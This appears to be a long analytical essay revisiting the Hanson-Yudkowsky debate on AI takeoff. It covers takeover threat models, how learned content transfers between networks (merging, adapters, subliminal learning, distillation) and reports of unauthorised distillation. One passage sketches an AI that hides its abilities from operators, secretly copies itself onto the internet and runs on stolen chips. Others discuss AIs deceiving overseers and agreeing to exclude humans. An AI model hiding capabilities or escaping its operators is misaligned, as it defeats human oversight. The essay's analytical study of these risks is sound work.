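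Yudkowsky would reject the addition, since he thinks four chimpanzees don't equal one human. He also thinks a small difference in ability can greatly change what an AI does. In the discussion with Christiano, he compared an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators with one that can hide everything. He expected the first to wait, because its operators would catch it, and the second to act. If so, a leader might need only a slight advantage over its rivals, at the right point. But an AI that can deceive its operators still has to defeat or deceive every other AI, and some of those may be nearly as good at detecting deception as it is at deceiving.

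### If the AIs trade freely

Yudkowsky argued that AI could endanger humans even without a single winner. In the post that set out the barrier, he also considered a world without it, where a community of different AIs could share content, code and insights, and each would get most of its improvements from the others. He wrote that in this case, too, "the humans are not out of the woods."

One barrier would remain between the AIs and human brains. A brain is undocumented, its owner can't rewrite it, and by his estimate its cells work at no more than a hundred cycles a second. He compared people in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. Even emulated humans might be left behind, since they would have the same messy design.

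One reason for hope is the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people can gain from trade with someone who is better than they are at everything, by specialising in whatever they are least bad at. Yudkowsky answered that this works only if their work is worth more than the effort of dealing with them. If an AI could do a job in a minute but needed an hour to explain it to a person and check the result, it would not hire the person even for free.

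This is a good argument that people would lose their jobs, but it doesn't yet show that they would die, because people who can't work can still live on rental income or savings. They would be ruined only if the AIs also stopped respecting their property. Yudkowsky expected this to happen because he thought the AIs would easily agree to cut humans out of their legal systems.

### Whether AIs' institutions would protect people

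Hanson argued that it would not be easy for AIs to attack humans, because an attack would endanger the institutions that keep the peace among AIs. He also asked why anyone should assume that AIs not specially designed to be friendly would be purely selfish.

He didn't expect people to keep most of the world's wealth. In "Two Visions Of Heritage" he wrote that future societies would not enforce a legal system that gave nearly all income to a few survivors from the past. But they would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. A tiny share of a vast economy would be plenty to live on. If the economy grew a billionfold and people owned a millionth of it, they would have a thousand times today's total output.

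The small size of that share helps Hanson's case, since the AIs would gain little by taking it, but even a small gain is worth having if the theft is easy and safe. His forecast also contains a tension, because if AIs can refuse to enforce the claims of a few rich survivors without collapsing their legal system, they may be able to drop humans' claims in the same way. Yudkowsky asked him to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would reject the old laws. Hanson replied only that he would consider writing a post about it.

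Much depends on whether the AIs would see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves. Older people today keep their property after they stop working, partly because younger people expect to grow old too. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it might want a rule that protects the obsolete, which would also cover humans. But the distinction between humans and AIs might be clear enough that AIs could attack humans without fearing for themselves. European settlers, for example, often kept property rights secure among themselves while taking land from the people already living there.

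Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds or source code. Yudkowsky thought this would help them coordinate against people, because each could check that the others would keep an agreement. But inspection could make any agreement between AIs more reliable, including a promise to protect people, if enough of them had a reason to make one.

Millidge is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about a world of many AIs. He argues that kindness, fairness and the urge to punish cheats evolved because cooperation is a strong competitive strategy, so competing AIs might develop similar values. He lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, repeated dealings in which reputations matter, and good communication.

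AIs might meet these conditions with one another, but people dealing with far more capable AIs would fail several of them, because people would be much weaker, have little to trade, and communicate very slowly. The values that emerged might therefore cover other AIs and exclude humans. Millidge is also hopeful because language models learn human ideas of right and wrong from human writing. This may make it easier to give AIs good values, but it doesn't guarantee that competition will preserve them.

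So a collective takeoff is not safe merely because nobody wins it. Unlike in a local takeoff, each AI still has equals whose reactions it must fear, but how much this protects people depends on whether the AIs' rules cover people too.

### Dangers without a single winner

Yudkowsky also disliked the prospect of many independent powers, even if they were not hostile to people. In "Singletons Rule OK", his post of 30 November, he used Bostrom's term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, such as an AI or a world government. He expected that without a singleton, agents would waste enormous resources on defence and on racing one another to seize the rest of the universe, and nobody could stop the cruellest of them from torturing minds they owned.

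Yudkowsky wanted central control even without a local takeoff. If fast self-improvement turned out to be impossible, he wanted emulated humans to set up a constitutional order controlled by majority vote. Hanson was wary of the total war that creating a singleton might require, though he allowed that people might want one if they could choose what kind.

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky sketched a takeoff by a single AI. A laboratory uses an AI to help build smaller ones, then applies the next version to itself and gives it ten times as much computing power. The AI becomes general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities. It secretly builds a version of itself elsewhere on the internet, which runs on stolen chips until it is superintelligent. Its improvements stay local because nobody knows about them, so the scenario would work even if every AI had the same design.

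In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky warned readers not to assume that his worldview depends on this sketch. He also expected that if one group saw warning signs and stopped, another would carry on and destroy the world. Sharing could make this problem worse. When methods spread easily, one project is less likely to get far ahead, but more groups can build a dangerous system, and all of them have to be careful.

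Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, express the same worry in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They illustrate it with a story about one AI, but their central argument is that developers can't reliably choose what a superintelligent AI will want, because they train these systems instead of designing them in detail. If that is true, it applies to ten equally matched AIs as well as to one. The ten might restrain each other, but competition alone would not give any of them a reason to care about people.

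In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power to AIs without a sudden takeoff and without any AI or developer pulling ahead. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, create, pay taxes and fight. As AIs take over these roles, institutions will have less need to respond to what people want, and people may gradually lose the power to change course. No AI has to plan this or break the law. Competition could be enough, because a firm or country that kept people in charge might lose to one that made decisions faster by using AIs instead.

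Hanson's hope relied on AIs preserving institutions for their own benefit. Kulveit and colleagues describe how those institutions could survive and keep working well for the AIs and firms that use them, while gradually ceasing to work for people. This scenario challenges Hanson's hope and is an alternative to the one Yudkowsky feared.

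## What neural networks can pass to one another directly

In 2008, Yudkowsky's claim that AIs of different designs could hardly trade what they had learned was difficult to test because no AI had learned very much. Neural networks have since learned a great deal, and researchers have tried to transfer some of it from one network to another without ordinary teaching by example. How well this works depends more on whether the two networks started out as the same network than on whether they share a design.

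### Weights, units and their order

A neural network consists of many units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total. In many networks, a unit whose total is negative passes on zero instead. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good, so the weights hold what the network has learned. The network's internal representation of an input is the list of numbers its units produce when processing it.

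A thermostat could use a network with two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, to calculate how far a room is from the right temperature in either direction. The input is the number of degrees above the target. A unit with weight 1 passes on the excess when the room is too warm, and a unit with weight −1 passes on the shortfall when it is too cold. The output unit adds the two numbers. The table shows the calculation for a room that is three degrees too cold.

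| | Weights of the hidden units | Numbers they pass on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 and −1 | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| Network B | −1 and 1 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Network B is network A with its hidden units swapped, and the two give the same answer at every temperature. But averaging their weights produces a network that outputs zero at every temperature, so it would never turn on the heating. Copying a single unit also fails. If an engineer replaces B's first unit with A's, B has two units that respond to warmth and none that respond to cold.

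Training normally starts from random weights, so which unit learns which function depends largely on chance. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculated in *Git Re-Basin* that the units in a network with three layers of 512 can be arranged in about 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways without changing what the network does. Two networks of the same design trained separately on the same data will therefore almost never have their units in the same order.

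### Networks with a common ancestor

This problem mostly goes away if both networks are fine-tuned versions of one base model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a unit that responded to dates in the base model probably still does in both versions. Engineers can then combine the two versions weight by weight.

One way to combine the skills of two fine-tuned models is to subtract the base model's weights from each model's weights, then add both sets of differences, called "task vectors", to the base. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 after training on legal questions and 0.47 after training on medical ones. The differences are +0.06 and −0.03, and adding both to the base gives 0.53. Doing this for every weight produces a model that may have both skills, with no further training. A developer can also weaken a behaviour, such as writing abusive text,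 by fine-tuning a copy to do it and subtracting the resulting task vector from the base model. Neither operation is guaranteed to work, because two skills may need the same weight to move in opposite directions, as in the legal and medical example.

Averaging fine-tuned versions of a model can also work well. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which the average of many fine-tuned models set a record on ImageNet, a large image recognition test. They also cite evidence that some fine-tuned versions of the same model don't average well.

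Adapters, which are small files of adjustments, store the changes more compactly. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the base model's weights fixed and adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights in the base model. A rank-8 adapter for that layer, in which each table is eight numbers wide, has 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A lower rank gives the adapter fewer independent ways to change the model.

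People already exchange adapters. *FREE-Switch* (2026), which presents a method for combining subjects and styles in generated pictures, used adapters for the image model FLUX that others had posted on the public site Hugging Face.

Adapters may work less well after an update to their base model. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested old adapters on several further-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The adapters worked best on the version that had gone through the longest series of updates, so the kind of update seems to matter as well as the amount.

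### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of transfer between related models, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers. The researcher fine-tunes another copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats. The student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

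How often a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends heavily on the training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, but a student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank increased. Students without adapters could also acquire the preference, but needed far more data. Feng and colleagues therefore dispute the earlier conclusion of Nief and colleagues that the effect depends on LoRA and is strongest at middle ranks.

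The effect can be fragile. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained students to prefer wolves under a standing instruction that introduced the model as ChatGPT. At the best rank, the students mentioned wolves in 98% of their answers under that instruction, but in about 1% when the instruction introduced the model as Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not pass between different base models, for example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Any language model can read a list of numbers, but in these tests only a model related to the teacher could pick up the preference from it. Yudkowsky expected much the same of AIs that had formed their concepts separately.

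*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher that it loves cats shifts its internal representations in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student from the same base model learns to imitate those numbers by shifting its own representations in nearly the same direction. Because that direction is also related to cats in that base model, the student acquires the preference too. A different base model lacks this link between the numbers and cats.

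To test this, they found such directions for ten traits in a Qwen model and in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Shifting a model in its own direction for a trait made it better at predicting number lists it had produced under that trait's influence. But shifting OLMo in its own direction made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

Trade in improvements would require systems to pass on abilities, not just preferences such as a liking for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer skills. They trained a Qwen model, the teacher, to count letters in a string of words until it was right 95% of the time. Then they fine-tuned a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after removing anything that mentioned letter counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60%.

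A repeat of the experiment used Nvidia's Nemotron model as the student. Its accuracy at counting letters was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 81%, but the transfer failed because the models were unrelated.

Even between related models, much of a skill can be lost in transfer. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task it could not have encountered before. The teacher's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the outputs and the student's for 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The student reached 38% only when it learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words. When it learned from the words alone, it picked up only the format of the answers.

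In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) question whether the two models must be related. They trained many students on number lists and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

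| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect appears between unrelated models too often to be chance, which is evidence against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must share their starting weights. But the effect is usually small, and the models tested were small and mostly acquired preferences for animals.

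Tang and colleagues got more consistent results when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next word. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. However, those probabilities cover animal names, so the preference was not well hidden. In one test with two Pythia models of different sizes, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger once the researchers left animal names out of the training.

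### Lining up networks that learned separately

In the thermostat example, an engineer who noticed that the units were in a different order could swap B's units back before averaging. Ainsworth and colleagues did this for image-recognition networks with thousands of units. One of their methods runs both networks on the same pictures and pairs up the units that respond in the same way. This resembles how Yudkowsky's two AIs would match their concepts of an apple. Another method compares only the weights, so it needs no pictures, and it takes seconds to minutes.

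The researchers judged the result by moving gradually from one network's weights to the other's and measuring how much worse the networks in between performed. Without reordering, they performed much worse. Reordering eliminated this drop in performance for networks that read handwritten digits and for a wide type of network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. On ImageNet, which is much harder, reordering removed 67% of the drop.

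They also tried to combine two networks trained on different data, one mostly on examples of fifty kinds of object and the other mostly on examples of another fifty. The merged network had a lower average error on the combined data than either original, though not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a network trained on all the data together. Merging more than two networks is harder. The original method for merging many networks lines each one up with the average of the rest, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a bad network. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs.

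All these networks had the same layout as their partners. Reordering can't match a layer of 768 units to one of 4,096.

### Do different models represent things alike?

Networks with different layouts need a translator that turns one network's representations into the other's. Such a translator is easier to build if both networks represent the world similarly. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one works with pictures and the other with text, because both are learning about the same world.

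One can test this by giving two networks the same thousand items and listing, for each item in each network, the ten others whose representations are closest to it. If the lists are similar, items that are close together in one network tend to be close together in the other. Other tests compare all the distances between the items' representations.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) tested whether such scores reflect real similarity between networks. Scores can rise just because the networks are bigger, or because researchers compare many layers and report the best match. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for these effects removed most of the trend in overall similarity, but the agreement about close neighbours remained. The networks placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

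The correction has not settled whether networks are converging. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it may have removed the overall trend, so networks may still be converging in this broader sense. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but admits that nobody agrees on what networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation and suggests that a better test would look at how networks use their representations in tasks. That test is also more useful for studying trade between AIs, and the most direct way to run it is to build a translator between networks and see what it can transmit.

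### Translating what a model has read

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues built translators that convert one text encoder's embeddings into another's. An encoder turns a passage of text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. Different encoders give the same passage completely different numbers.

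The researchers trained the translator on about a million passages per encoder, with no passage shared between the two sets. Training rewarded translations that resembled real embeddings from the target encoder, preserved the distances between passages, and returned to the original numbers when translated back. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

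They tested the translation by checking whether a translated embedding was closer to the correct passage than to any of 8,191 others. It was closer 99% of the time when translating from an encoder called GTR to one called Granite, and 84% of the time from GTR to another called E5. The results for some other pairs are less informative, because the encoders were so similar that their embeddings matched without translation.

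The translators were trained on search questions and Wikipedia text. On hospital records, the success rate fell to 51% for translation from GTR to Granite, and to 1% from GTR to E5. This seriously limits any trade in knowledge, because a buyer is most likely to lack specialised material.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected language models while the models were answering questions. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each fragment and uses them when it writes its answer. The researchers trained a small neural network to convert one model's stored results and blend them into another's. They used models of various sizes from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

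The connected models were on average 6.4% to 14.2% more accurate than single models. They also did about 3% to 5% better than pairs in which one model wrote an analysis for the other to read, so ordinary text provided part of the benefit. The direct connection was also faster. One pair of small models took about 0.45 seconds to answer when connected directly, compared with 1.6 seconds when they communicated in text.

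Unlike the translator for embeddings, the connecting network needed paired examples, in which both models processed the same text. These are easy to produce, since any text can be run through both models, and the researchers used 500,000 samples. But each connecting network works in only one direction between two particular models, so linking many models without a common format would require training many networks.

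Neither system transfers an ability. Someone who reads a translation of a doctor's notes can learn what the doctor wrote about one patient, but not how to diagnose the next. Similarly, the target encoder gets no better at encoding hospital records when it receives a translated embedding. *Cache-to-Cache* left the weights of both models unchanged, so the receiving model loses the benefit as soon as the other model is disconnected.

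### Moving a skill to a different base model

To give a network a lasting new ability, engineers have to change its weights or add to them. Adapters can do this and would be convenient to trade, but *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) notes that adapters for separately trained base models may use incompatible internal coordinates. The paper examines adapters whose changes to different base models are nearly orthogonal, meaning they have almost nothing in common as lists of numbers.

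Researchers have tried several ways around this. *GRAFT* (2026) describes an earlier method, Trans-LoRA, which generates many examples of a task from a few. The old model, with its adapter, then serves as the teacher for a new adapter on the new base model. This avoids collecting the original training data again, but the new adapter learns the skill from the old model's outputs instead of receiving the old adapter's weights.

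LoRA-X, from 2025, does move adapters between base models, without training or data on the receiving side. However, the adapter's maker has to prepare for this by confining the adapter to certain directions in the weights of its base model, and the new base model must have compatible directions. In effect, this is a standard that makers have to adopt before they know who will want the adapter.

*DART* (2026) describes how to convert existing adapters for video generators to work with a new model without further training. According to the paper, a conversion can preserve an adapter's mathematical properties without preserving its effect on the video, so the method also measures how the converted adapter acts on the new model. An older approach, X-Adapter, trains extra layers that translate features from an old image generator and uses them to guide its successor.

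More modestly, *GRAFT* takes an adapter made for one base model and uses it as the starting point for training on another, with examples of a new task. Knowledge from the first model may give this training a head start, but the second model still needs some training.

Engineers can sometimes move an adapter from one base model to another, but this generally requires new training, an adapter that its maker designed to be portable, or a new model that happens to be compatible.

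### How the premises of 2008 have held up

Yudkowsky's main premise was that learned content is very hard to move between AIs of different designs. This is still largely right for abilities, because the reliable methods make the receiving model learn them again, though sometimes with help from the old model. The premise was too pessimistic about encodings of what a model has just read. A few researchers have used public data and modest training to build translators for these encodings that work, at least on familiar kinds of text.

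He also expected difficulty in transferring what two copies of one program had learned separately. He was right that their contents don't match directly, as the thermostat example shows. But for image classifiers, a computer can often work out the matching in minutes, and some then match well enough to be merged with no loss. The results on ImageNet and the weak subliminal transfer between separately trained language models suggest that the problem is harder in larger systems.

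These experiments are less relevant to his premise that changes to an AI's own code are just as hard to trade, because they involved weights and stored results, not code. The nearest equivalent is an adapter, which improves one system by changing its internals and does tend to be tied to that system. A better training method is more like the general insights that he expected to be easier to trade.

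Hanson's exception for AIs of one code family has held up best, but he should have defined the family by base model rather than by code. Two language models can run on identical code and still be unable to use each other's adapters if they started from different random weights. A shared base model makes trade easy, as Hanson expected a shared standard to do. Two rival firms that fine-tune the same base model can therefore exchange improvements easily, while a single firm may be unable to move an adapter from its old base model to its new one.

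This is a problem for Yudkowsky's own scenario. An AI that fine-tunes itself can keep building on the same weights, but he expected the largest gains to come from a better architecture. An AI that gave itself a new architecture could not simply copy its old weights into it. It would have to relearn much of what it knew, using its earlier version as a teacher. The barrier would then slow the leader's own improvement, and the leader would keep an advantage over its rivals only to the extent that they could not learn from the same teacher.

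## Copying through outputs, open weights and common protocols

Engineers can rarely move an ability directly from one network into an unrelated one, but a company has easier ways to get a rival's ability, and none of them require the two systems to share a design. The company can question the rival's model and train its own on the answers, download a model whose weights are public, read a paper that explains the method, or hire somebody who worked on it.

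### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, the work usually goes like this:

1. Developers collect many tasks, such as maths problems or requests for code.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally writing out its working as well as the result.
3. The developers throw away bad answers. They can compare a maths result with a known solution and test code by running it.
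4. They fine-tune the student on the rest. At each point in an answer, training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the piece of text the teacher wrote next.

After enough examples, the student writes similar working for new problems.

Text works as a common format because every language model can read and write it. Two models may split a word differently, one dividing "unripe" into "un" and "ripe" and the other into "unr" and "ipe", but both can use the same text. Yudkowsky's two AIs couldn't share knowledge because one stored apples as number 4071 and the other as 902. Distillation doesn't require matching those numbers. The teacher model writes that a bruised apple should go to the juice press, and training builds whatever internal concepts the student model needs to write the same thing.

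In the subliminal learning experiments, skills hardly passed between unrelated models because the researchers had removed every mention of those skills from the teacher's answers. In ordinary distillation, the teacher's answers show the skills.

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that no content has moved between the AIs, since the student learns for itself from data, which he had always allowed. But he expected AIs to relearn from standard data instead of getting anything from one another, and a good teacher's answers are much better than standard data. The teacher may have needed a huge number of failed attempts to learn to solve a certain kind of problem, while the student receives only the solutions.

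### What DeepSeek's students learned

The Chinese company DeepSeek measured how much this saves in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. It then used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several smaller models on them. These were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so they differed from R1 in maker and design as well as size. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 671 billion weights on each piece of text, while the smaller models have 1.5 to 70 billion weights and use all of them.

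The table gives the percentage of problems solved in AIME 2024 (an American mathematics contest), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
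| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The most useful comparison is between the two Qwen models with 32 billion weights. One was trained on R1's answers. The other went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science, and did worse on all three tests. At least for models of this size, relearning from experience therefore took more computation and achieved less than learning from a teacher. In terms of the invented prices for knowledge packages earlier, importing was the better choice, and nobody had to build a translator to do it.

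The smallest student beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics but did much worse in science and programming, so a student may acquire a narrow skill without becoming a better model overall. None of the students in the table matched R1 on any test. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore keep a follower close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake the leader.

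DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, so it could read all of its reasoning and query it as often as it liked. An outsider usually sees less of the reasoning and can make fewer queries.

### Distillation without permission

American developers claim that outsiders have managed it anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and DeepSeek used some of its prompts to ask Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

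OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September 2026, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company counted 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract its models' hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI linked a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether one organisation had run the whole campaign. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

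The American government went further than either company. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek had released V3, R1 and an update to each. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but as written the list can't explain how DeepSeek made R1.

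All these accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that compete with the Chinese ones, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports, which it already supported. China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* At least one American firm has reportedly learned from a Chinese model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help generate early training data. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that many people accuse the American developers themselves of training on others' work without permission.

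Even if the accusations are true, they show that rivals collected answers but give much less evidence of how much those answers improved the rivals' models. DeepSeek trained its small student models on the R1 set of 800,000 examples, so the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it would be a modest addition to a large training programme. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax would be about sixteen times the size of the R1 set. This comparison is rough, because one long exchange about a coding project can be as useful as many short ones, and the developer of a large model may want a teacher model's judgements of its own model's answers more than answers to copy.

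### Weights, papers, software and people

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who only wants to use the model can do so without distilling it. Open-weight models are now very common. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports 2.5 million public models and 13 million users on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, though most of the models are probably variants of a much smaller number. Publishing weights also creates families of related models, within which it is easy to share adapters and other changes to weights.

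But having a model's weights isn't enough to know how to make the next one. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a complete account of its training data, according to Tech.eu. A Swiss public consortium, however, did release its weights, data and training code. The strongest open models also need hardware that few people own. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup for it uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who can download the model would have to pay a company to run it.

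Published methods provide some of the information that the weights leave out. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training method in which the model answers each question 16 times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The researchers used it on their own mixture-of-experts model and on Qwen. The paper also describes approaches that failed, which may save other laboratories from trying them. As with the published algorithms discussed earlier, people understood the methods, so no AI had to be able to do AI theory.

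Shared software spreads improvements with even less effort. Many laboratories build networks with PyTorch, a free library that began at Meta, and many companies run trained models with vLLM, another free program. When someone makes either one faster, everyone who installs the update benefits, even if they don't understand what changed.

Employees who change jobs can take with them knowledge that companies leave out of their papers. If GPT-4's progress really came from a hundred little things, an engineer who worked on it would know some of them and, just as usefully, what hadn't worked. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. It does protect trade secrets, but a company will find it hard to prove that a former engineer skipped an experiment because she remembered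 that it had failed.

### What agent protocols carry

Two protocols now standardise much of how AI agents connect to other software. They are the closest thing in today's AI to the agreed standards Hanson had in mind.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and sources of information. A program called a server gives the name, description and required inputs of each tool it offers. When a model calls a tool, the application sends a request in the agreed form and the server returns the result. Each application and each tool therefore needs only one connector, as it would with Hanson's common format.

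Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do. Another agent can then send it a message, which may open a task with its own number and a status such as working, waiting for more information or finished. The sender can follow the task's progress and collect the result. In the apple example, the supermarket's agent could find the packing firm's agent, send it photographs and receive a list of bruised apples without either firm knowing what model the other uses.

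Neither protocol now belongs to a single AI company. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software projects, in June 2025, and Anthropic transferred MCP to a new fund within the same foundation that December. More than 100 companies had declared support for A2A when Google handed it over, and Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers at the time of its transfer. Neither figure measures how much work passes through the protocols, and both matter less than the adoption of MCP by Anthropic's competitors. Strauss (2026), in *Where Does Intelligence Reside?*, credits MCP with creating a large market in specialised tools that rival laboratories can all use.

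So Hanson was right that commercial developers would work harder on compatibility than the researchers he knew in 2008. But they have standardised requests and results, which helps firms trade finished services. Neither protocol transfers what a model has learned, and the packing firm's contract might forbid the supermarket from training its own model on the answers.

Some proposals from 2026 would go further. Strauss's group, the AI Disclosures Project, is setting up a consortium to write open specifications for portable AI memory, so that an agent's records about a user or a job could move to another company's agent. It also plans a marketplace for "skills" that different agents can use. A skill might be a page of instructions for preparing a certain tax form, learned from many failed attempts. This resembles what Hanson meant by content. It is small, one can add or remove it without changing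 anything else, and any model that reads well enough can use it without further training. Its value still depends on the model, since a weak one may fail to follow instructions that a strong one needs to read only once.

*Scaling Out Superintelligence* (2026) proposes an "Internet of Cognition" because today's agents exchange messages but don't share intentions or context. Its protocols would carry an agent's state at three levels, called latent, compressed and semantic. The latent level would presumably involve the numbers inside a model, which are hard to translate between unrelated networks. Memories and skills written in ordinary language don't need that translation, so they seem more likely to be widely adopted first.

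### How far behind the followers are

If all these routes work well, laggards should stay close to the leader. Researchers usually check this by measuring how long the best open-weight models take to match the best models of any kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in data up to October 2025. Epoch AI's newer estimate, in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, is an average of four months for January to May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and measured the time since the last date on which no model was significantly better.

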